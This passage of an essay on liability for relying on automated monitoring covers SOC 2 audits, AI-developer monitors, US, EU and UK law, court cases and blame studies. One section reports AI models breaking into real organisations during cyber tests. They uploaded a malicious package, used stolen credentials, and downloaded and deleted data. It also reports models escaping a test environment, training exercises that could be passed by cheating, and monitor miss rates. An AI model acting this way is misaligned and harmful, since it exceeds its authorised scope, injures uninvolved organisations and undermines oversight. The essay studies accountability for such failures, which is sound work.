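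A lawsuit in Texas tests how far liability for a security breach can extend beyond the company that was breached. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used software library made by Berrie AI, which had obtained its security certificates through Delve. The code was available for about 40 minutes, and the recruitment company Mercor was among those affected. ComplianceHub reports that Heidi White and Kristen Beltran sued Mercor, Berrie AI and Delve on behalf of people affected by the breach. The allegations are unproven.

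Mercor was not a Delve customer. The plaintiffs will probably have to show that someone relied on LiteLLM's certificates and that an honest audit would have prevented the theft or led Mercor to avoid the library. That is hard to prove because companies with sound audits also get hacked. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reports that Delve also certified Context AI, whose security incident led to a breach at the web-hosting company Vercel. The same problem applies in that case.

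A careful buyer could have found some warning signs in advance. ComplianceHub advises asking for the full audit report, checking the auditor's credentials independently, and finding out which controls the auditor tested and when. It also considers three certifications for under $15,000 in under 60 days suspicious. These checks require no technical expertise, so a court could reasonably expect them of a company about to trust a supplier with sensitive data.

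The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has since told those who inspect accounting firms to examine SOC 2 work more closely. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that inspectors who see signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines, may compare about five of a firm's audits. Audits do not meet professional standards if their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because nobody adapted them to the client. The guidance does not name Delve. Lema recounts that the AICPA, in a separate notice about a compliance vendor, promised action against any of its members who had done substandard work or lacked a licence. The AICPA can discipline those accountants, but customers who want their money back will have to sue.

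## AI developers that use automated monitors

An AI developer that monitors its own models usually has no vendor to blame, because it made both the models and the monitor. The work resembles transaction monitoring at a bank. AI agents write code, run experiments and attack practice networks, and they take too many actions for people to review them all. Another AI model therefore reads the transcript, the record of what an agent wrote and did, and flags suspicious behaviour for a person to examine. Live monitors can block an action before it happens, while offline monitors read the transcript afterwards.

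### Seven test runs that nobody noticed

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during seven test runs. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's network and find secret information. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the test environments. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

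In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records.

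Anthropic looked for incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations only after its rival OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began its review two days later and found three incidents within a day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the incidents either.

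That review, an AI search of about 141,000 runs, overlooked a set of transcripts. In August, while collecting records for an outside investigation, staff found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The scan found the four known incidents and no others as serious. This is only mildly reassuring. A scan that catches half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and the staff who designed this one already knew what the four looked like.

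### The decisions behind the incidents

In its reports, Anthropic traces the incidents to several human decisions and omissions. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes most of the changes that followed.

| What people did or left undone | What changed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither checked every connection | Testers should confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed |
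| The prompts described the environment wrongly and set no limits on where to look | Prompts should list permitted targets and forbid use of the internet |
| Some models could not reach their intended target | Testers should confirm that each task is solvable |
| Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of test transcripts afterwards | A live monitor blocks the action, ends the test and alerts a person |
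| Anthropic left certain safety exercises out of Mythos 5's training | The company has expanded those exercises |

The fourth row matters most for responsibility, because somebody chose what to monitor. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it was already monitoring its own coding agents. But it paid too little attention to tests, especially those in outside firms' environments. A practice network full of fictional companies can look low-risk. American Express's bank made a comparable mistake in its risk assessment.

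The training decision is harder to criticise, because a competent executive could have made the same choice on the evidence available. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not complete a task. Anthropic chose the other version, which employees found much more usable, although it scored slightly worse on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that this was a mistake, but at the time the difference in scores was within the normal variation between training runs, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy.

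At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged some training exercises that a model could pass by cheating, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false positives. The company suspects that flawed exercises contributed to the incidents, though it has not found a single root cause. By spring it was producing exercises faster than its reviewers could vet them, so a reviewer who wrongly dismissed a flag could reasonably blame the workload. Anthropic froze changes to the exercises for about a month and is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

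### Who answered

Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It did not blame Irregular, which is conducting its own investigation, or name any employees. The company called this a blameless postmortem, a software engineering practice of looking for the causes of a failure without blaming individuals, so that staff have less reason to hide mistakes.

The practice is good for finding faults but does not make anyone answer to an outsider. Anthropic was investigating itself, and its first account was too generous. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It also admitted relying too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

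METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. It does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its findings could embarrass Anthropic, but METR has no power to fine the company.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm. They can comply by following the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a chapter that the European Commission says is relevant only to a small number of providers. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that they can also comply in another way. Meta, for example, declined to sign the code.

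A signatory promises to allocate responsibility for systemic risk throughout the company. For example, a board committee might oversee the risk, executives might manage the risks from the models they develop, a chief risk officer might support and monitor that work, and internal or external auditors might check it. The signatory also promises to give these people enough staff, money and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy for developers, has a heading for each of these promises.

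After a missed case, such a plan would show who was supposed to test the monitor, much as a British bank's responsibilities map does. But the Act lets the Commission fine only the company, and only for an intentional or negligent breach. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. The Act's better-known provisions on human oversight, Articles 14 and 26, cover high-risk systems and would not normally apply to a developer monitoring its own agents.

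### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that its models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, and the company must also send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of that use.

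The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the penalty applies to large frontier developers, so it does not apply to the employee who ran the monitor. Steptoe's examples of violations include failing to publish the framework and failing to report a critical safety incident.

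A developer also breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework. If it promised to monitor every cybersecurity test but monitored only a sample, California could penalise it even if no model misbehaved. A developer that had promised only to monitor a sample would not face that penalty, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises modest.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic's incidents probably did not qualify, because the definition mostly requires injury, death or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Even if the law had covered the January incident, the deadline would have run from August, when it was discovered. Because developers only have to report incidents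 they discover, a developer with weak monitoring has fewer reports to make.

The law partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and must share those reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. A report shared this way could later help shareholders prove that directors ignored a red flag.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, also places its duties on large developers, not on individuals. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill legislators passed in 2025 set those limits at $10 million and $30 million, and would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.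 Without that ban, the Act mainly penalises developers for failing to publish or report information, or for making false statements, not for relying on a poor monitor.

These sums are small for companies of this size. Bank of America's penalties for its money-laundering and sanctions failings were about 1,200 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. An external auditor checks the controls independently,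 and a committee of independent directors receives reports from the other three layers.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies later agreed that by December 31 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a first board committee meeting by then. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

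The accord carries no penalty, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce it. It could still have legal effect. A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor could face a case for deceiving the public, and a court deciding what a careful developer does might consider what six developers promised to do. The second layer is the most useful for preventing missed cases because it requires someone to test the monitor. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the allegations against Delve show that an audit is of little use if the auditor does not do the tests.

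### People harmed by a model

The organisations that Claude broke into would have to rely on ordinary law. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may show how much that law can help them. Duball reports that the plaintiffs are suing under California's computer-crime statute and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence.

A separate California law, also in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the harm. The computer-crime statute generally requires knowing access to a system, and barring the autonomy defence does not prove knowledge, so the plaintiffs may need evidence that people at OpenAI knew what the models were likely to do. A negligence claim would not require proof of this knowledge, but it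 would raise the question of how much a developer may rely on its monitors.

### Relying on a monitor with published weaknesses

Most overseers have little idea how much their software misses. Anthropic has published some evidence from running three of the incidents through monitors that were not in use during the tests. They included auto mode, which blocks risky actions in Anthropic's coding product, and an offline monitor for its internal agents.

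| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Would the offline monitor have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably not; it flagged about 1% of actions |
| Internal research model | 7% | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Yes; it flagged about 50% of actions |

Anyone who relies on one of these tools now has notice of its weaknesses, as Park had notice of problems in Acme's warehouses. A developer that used only the offline monitor for similar tests, and missed a similar attack, could hardly call that choice reasonable. Using both would be easier to defend, since at least one would probably have stopped or caught each incident, although there were only three. Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but it built them after the incidents, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

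A published weakness does not make a monitor useless for everything else. It mainly increases how much an overseer should spend on other precautions. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Hand suggested that a person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

*B < P × L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a developer runs 140,000 tests a year, and seven would each cause $500,000 of harm unless the monitor stopped them. If the monitor misses 5% of such cases, the expected loss is:

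*7 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $175,000*

The expected loss is $1.25 per test. If the maker then publishes results showing that the monitor misses 50%, the expected loss rises to $1.75 million, or $12.50 per test. Suppose that checking the internet connection before each test costs $5 and would prevent all seven incidents. On Hand's reasoning, the developer could skip the check before the results came out but not afterwards. Real harms from AI are much harder to estimate, but checking a connection is cheap, and Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

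A developer that publishes its monitor's failures makes its own reliance on the monitor harder to defend, but one that found the same failures and hid them would be worse off if the records came out. In California, it might also have made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. As with alert thresholds, developers have an incentive not to test unless regulators require it. Regulators could also reduce penalties for developers that disclose weaknesses and act on them, as OFAC did when TradeStation reported itself.

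A developer needs to re-test its monitor on each new model, because even a good test result goes out of date. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). Anthropic's offline monitor flagged about half of what Opus 4.7 did during its attack but missed the more serious attack by the newer Mythos 5. A manager who saw only the Opus 4.7 result would have had no reason to expect that miss.

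## When a monitoring system works as a defence

A monitor with known weaknesses can still help those who used it. In *Stone v. Ritter*, directors escaped liability because they had a reporting system, even though it missed a fraud. US securities law also gives brokerage supervisors a defence if they followed reasonable procedures. Whole organisations can benefit too, mainly in criminal cases. American law generally makes a company guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, even if it told them not to. A good compliance programme therefore seldom prevents a conviction in the US, but it can lead prosecutors not to bring charges, or reduce the fine. In the UK it can be a complete defence to certain charges.

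### A smaller fine

US federal judges consult the Sentencing Guidelines when they punish a company. Section 8B2.1, in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2013), sets the test for an effective programme. The company must have used "due diligence to prevent and detect criminal conduct" and encouraged its staff to obey the law. Among other things, it must periodically reassess its risks, monitor and audit its business for crime, and evaluate the programme itself. Whoever runs the programme from day to day must have adequate resources and access to the board. Failing to catch the crime does not by itself make a programme ineffective.

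The judge starts from a base fine, which reflects the seriousness of the crime, and multiplies it according to a culpability score. The score starts at five points, and an effective programme removes three. If the base fine is $10 million and nothing else changes the score:

*Score of 5: $10 million × (1.0 to 2.0) = $10 million to $20 million*

*Score of 2: $10 million × (0.4 to 0.8) = $4 million to $8 million*

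A company loses this credit if it unreasonably delayed reporting the crime after discovering it, and usually also if senior managers took part.

In its review of thirty years of these rules, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022) described a "carrot and stick" philosophy, but only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had their scores reduced for an effective programme. That figure probably understates how much good programmes help, because a company with a convincing one can show it to prosecutors, who may then decide not to charge it.

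### What prosecutors ask about AI

Prosecutors use the DOJ Criminal Division's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) when they decide whether to charge a company and on what terms to settle. They ask whether the company's compliance programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice.

Prosecutors may ask a company that uses AI in its compliance programme how it tests whether the AI works as intended, what standard of human decision-making it compares the AI with, and how quickly it can correct the AI's mistakes. They may also ask how it measures the "accuracy, precision, or recall" of its data models. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be misconduct, and recall is the share of misconduct that the software flags. In the earlier banking example, raising the threshold increased precision from 7% to 11% but cut recall from 80% to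 55%, so a bank that measured only precision would have thought its software had improved.

Prosecutors may also ask whether the company refused its compliance staff's requests for resources, and whether it spends far more on technology to find business than to detect misconduct. Appel (2026), in *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*, reports that the head of the Criminal Division, Tysen Duva, urged boards and executives in October 2026 to approve ample resources for compliance.

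On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent prosecutors a memo that adds to these questions. Robinson (2026) explains in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that handing a task to AI does not shield a company or its people from criminal law. Prosecutors should look at what the company allowed the system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks. Weak controls generally do not prove criminal intent, although Blanche noted exceptions such as the Bank Secrecy Act.

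*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Blanche also told prosecutors they may credit a programme that gave AI risks appropriate attention "even if it fails to prevent misconduct". Detecting the problem early enough for the company to fix and report it is strong evidence that the programme worked, but merely instructing an AI system to "follow the law" is not.

The memo's most practical demand is that prosecutors ask whether a company's records allow "a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and were warned about, and of what the AI did. Blanche gave the example of a company that arranges for its AI provider to store no prompts or outputs. Prosecutors should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks. A company that relies on monitoring software would presumably want to keep each item's score, the threshold that applied at the time,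 the name of whoever closed the alert, and any complaints about the software.

The memo creates no new legal obligations, so ignoring it is not an offence. The Department of Justice's announcement of the memo (2026) quoted Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's AI task force, encouraging companies to limit what agents may do, monitor them in real time and "welcome independent testing".

### Morgan Stanley and Garth Peterson

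The investment bank Morgan Stanley is the best-known company to benefit from its compliance programme. Garth Peterson, a managing director in its Chinese property business, arranged for the bank to sell a stake in a Shanghai tower to a company that he said belonged to the local government. The company actually belonged to Peterson, a Chinese official and a Canadian lawyer, and it paid less than market value for the stake. Peterson pleaded guilty in 2012 to conspiring to evade the bank's internal controls and was sentenced to nine months in prison.

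The Justice Department declined to charge Morgan Stanley. It explained that the bank had trained Peterson on anti-bribery law seven times and reminded him of it at least 35 times. The bank had also monitored transactions, audited employees and deals at random, and tested for illicit payments.

Thirty-five reminders did not stop Peterson, and the monitoring missed him for years. The programme still helped Morgan Stanley because prosecutors could see that he had deceived a bank that was trying to stop people like him. It is hard to know how much it helped, since the bank also reported the matter voluntarily and cooperated. Prosecutors used their discretion, so another company cannot claim the same treatment as a right. Paul Weiss' *DOJ releases first ever department wide corporate enforcement policy* explains that, under its 2026 policy, the Department still expects companies to analyse why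 misconduct happened, run effective risk-based programmes and keep business records.

### The British defence

From September 1, 2025, a large organisation in the UK commits an offence if someone working for it commits fraud to benefit the organisation or its clients, even if no senior manager knew. The organisation has a complete defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none. The Home Office's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), the official guidance, explains that the organisation must prove this defence on the balance of probabilities, meaning the defence is more likely than not to be true.

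An organisation is large if it meets two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. Osier could not commit this offence over the sham supplier, because it has only sixty employees and was the victim.

That second point matters for larger companies too. Much monitoring software looks for people stealing from the company, for example through false invoices, but the offence concerns people who cheat others for the company's benefit, such as accountants who inflate profits to attract investors. A company that scanned every invoice but never checked what its sales staff told customers might have no defence if a salesperson lied to win a contract. The Home Office warns that organisations may need to extend their existing detection measures to such frauds.

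The Home Office suggests that companies consider using AI to find possible frauds. It recommends that people who did not write the prevention plan test it. A company may decide not to guard against a particular risk, but should record who made that decision. Failing to assess the risks at all will rarely be reasonable, and a court may disregard an outdated assessment.

No court appears to have decided what counts as reasonable procedures under this offence. In 2018, Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 employees, relied on a similar defence under the UK's bribery law. It pointed to its small size and ordinary financial controls, and it had reported the bribes itself, but a jury convicted it.

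### What the tests have in common

| Test | What a good system can achieve | Whom the company must persuade |
|---|---|---|
| US Sentencing Guidelines | A lower fine | A judge, after conviction |
| US Justice Department guidance | No charge, or a better settlement | Prosecutors |
| UK fraud offence | Acquittal | A jury |

Under each test, a company that relies on software needs to show that it chose a tool suited to its risks, tested it, paid for enough people to use it, and acted on what they found. Osier would fail on nearly all of these requirements, but a company can fail on any one of them. American Express's bank looked mainly at the wrong products. U.S. Bank had too few analysts, and when tests showed what it was missing, it stopped the tests. Merrill Lynch tested its threshold and then left it alone for more than three years.

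### When courts accepted software and when they did not

Courts have more experience of judging software in another field, document review for litigation. Each side in an American lawsuit must normally hand over relevant documents but may withhold privileged ones, such as confidential letters to its lawyers. Software now does much of the sorting, and it sometimes releases privileged documents or withholds ones that should be handed over.

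In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008), the defendants searched their files for about 70 keywords to find privileged documents and handed over the rest, which included 165 documents that the defendants said were privileged. They had earlier proposed an agreement that would have let them take back such documents, but abandoned it. Judge Paul Grimm ruled that they had lost the privilege, because they could not explain how they had chosen the keywords or show that the people who chose them were qualified to do so. They also had no evidence that anyone had checked a sample of the documents the search had not flagged.

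Later that year, Congress adopted Federal Rule of Evidence 502. It preserves privilege after an accidental disclosure if the party took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and acted promptly to correct it. Under the official note to the rule, using advanced software to screen documents may count as reasonable steps, depending on the circumstances. A party need not search for mistakes after handing over its documents, but it must follow up on obvious signs of one. The rule therefore treats an overlooked document much as other laws treat a missed case, because both depend on the precautions taken and the response to warning signs.

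In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Judge Andrew Peck became the first American judge to approve predictive coding, in which lawyers label some documents and software learns to score the rest. Several women were suing an advertising group for sex discrimination, and the case involved about three million emails. The lawyers planned to label a random sample of 2,399 emails, correct the software's results over seven rounds, and then check another 2,399 that the software had rejected.

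The sample size comes from a standard formula for estimating a percentage to within two points, with 95% confidence:

*n = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,401*

Adjusting for the total number of emails lowers the required sample size to 2,399. But a margin of error of two percentage points is large for rare items. If 12 of the 2,399 rejected emails sampled had been relevant, the best estimate would be that 0.5% were relevant, or about 15,000 missed among three million. The true number could plausibly have been half that or nearly double.

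To limit the cost, the defendants wanted to hand over relevant emails only from the 40,000 with the highest scores. Peck accepted that cost matters but refused to approve the limit before seeing the results, because nobody yet knew what it would leave out. An executive who caps alerts to fit the budget is setting the same kind of limit.

In 2015, Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* that courts would now allow a party to use such software if it wanted to. He also warned against holding the software to a higher standard than keyword searches or human review, which also produce errors.

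These cases give limited support to an overseer who relies on tested software to monitor payments. In litigation, the opponent can see the proposed method and object before anyone relies on it, but nobody does this when a company sets up its own monitoring. The people who wrote the old emails were also usually not trying to fool the software, as fraudsters do. And the judges were deciding how to run a lawsuit, not whether anyone was liable for failing to catch misconduct.

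### Who gets the blame

Jurors and regulators may also react to delegation in ways that the legal tests do not capture. Experiments on blame give mixed results.

Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) had groups of four people share 20 points. One player could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair one that gave nine points each to that player and a second player, and one each to the other two. The first player could also leave the choice to the second. Afterwards, one of the other two could pay to deduct points from the rest of the group. When the second player picked the unfair split, that player received most of the punishment, and the one who had delegated received much less. The first players seem to have expected this, since more than half of them delegated when punishment was possible, compared with about one in six when it was not.

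Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman (2013) found that delegation deflected blame even when the second player could choose only between two equally unfair splits. This suggests that people whose job is to click "approve" may be blamed for outcomes they have little power to change.

Blame does not seem to shift so easily to a machine. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

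| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it, but the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The differences between the first two rows were small enough to be chance, so using AI gave the radiologist little or no protection when the AI also missed the problem. When the AI was right, using it weakened the radiologist's defence. Evidence about the AI's accuracy helped more. When jurors also learned how rarely the AI was wrong when it cleared a scan, the share who sided with the patient over a bleed that both the AI and the radiologist had missed fell from 50% to 34%.

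Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked overseers how responsible they felt for a drone crash. The 274 participants watched videos of a delivery drone and had seven seconds to choose how to rescue it from each of ten critical situations. An AI system let them choose from all six possible actions, or from only four, two or one. The drone crashed in the last round whatever they did. People with a single option made the best decisions overall but felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants could also reject every option, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

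It is less clear whether the restricted participants blamed the AI instead. According to the paper's summary, their view of the AI's responsibility did not change, but the detailed results show a difference between people with one option and people with six.

The experiments reached different results partly because they examined the responsibility of people in different roles. In the first, the delegate was a person who made a free choice and profited from it. Monitoring software does not profit, and nobody can take points away from it. The radiologist kept the final decision and so resembled the second player more than the first. Faas and colleagues measured what overseers felt, but an approver who feels blameless can still be liable.

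None of the experiments tested an executive who buys a tool, sets its threshold and puts a junior employee in charge of the alerts. I would guess from their results that putting the employee in charge would reduce the executive's blame more than using the software would.

### Why the defence is usually weak

An overseer who relies on a human expert can say that the expert decided where to look, but with monitoring software the overseer has usually made that decision. Someone at the company chose the data feeds, the threshold and the number of staff, so a missed case often results from one of those choices. Keeping the vendor's default setting, as Osier's chief executive did, is also a choice.

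Software also leaves better evidence than people do. A clerk who feels uneasy about an invoice but moves on leaves no record. Osier's tool recorded a score for every invoice from the sham supplier, and after the fraud came to light, anyone could sort the records by supplier and see the pattern. Hindsight makes such a pattern look more obvious than it was, because thousands of honest invoices had similar scores. A fair judge would ask what a competent person would have seen at the time, but the company would still have to explain the log. Deleting it would not help much, because American prosecutors would ask why the company had kept no records, and a British company that has to prove its procedures were reasonable would lose evidence it needs.

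A human delegate has a reason to be careful because they can lose their job or professional licence, and this gives the overseer a reason to trust them. Nobody can punish a monitoring tool, so the overseer needs test results to justify the same trust. To deter future failures, a regulator has to penalise a person or an organisation, and the tool's vendor often has no duty to the regulator.

### Should the law offer a safe harbour?

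A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet conditions set in advance. The best argument for one here is that overseers who test their software now risk creating evidence against themselves, as Merrill did. A safe harbour would give them a reason to test by protecting those who tested properly and fixed what they found within a set time.

Prosecutors can already reward such overseers, as they did Morgan Stanley, but a company deciding whether to run a test cannot count on their discretion. A fixed rule would be more predictable. It would especially help small organisations, which cannot easily guess what a court will later call reasonable.

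Some rules already work this way. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised standard. A Texas law on AI, in force since January 2026, can protect a company that discovers its own violation through testing. In a joint statement in 2018, US bank regulators promised not to assume that a bank's existing monitoring was deficient just because an AI trial found suspicious activity the old system had missed. That promise addresses the fear that testing a new system will get a bank blamed for the old one's failures, but as a policy statement it does not bind a court.

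The main objection is that overseers would do what the standard required and then stop. A company could collect certificates as worthless as Delve's allegedly were instead of looking for misconduct. Standards and test results also go out of date, so a test passed in spring might protect a company that was missing nearly all misconduct by autumn. People who lost money would have nobody to sue. The Home Office refused to make its guidance a safe harbour because a company may face unusual risks that general guidance does not address.

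A narrower rule would answer much of this objection. It could protect overseers only from penalties, not from victims' compensation claims, and only for faults they found, reported and promptly fixed. A company could not qualify with paperwork alone, and Merrill would not have qualified because it left its threshold unchanged for years. Regulators would still have to check the repairs, since even a prompt repair can be incomplete, as Metro Bank's first attempt was.
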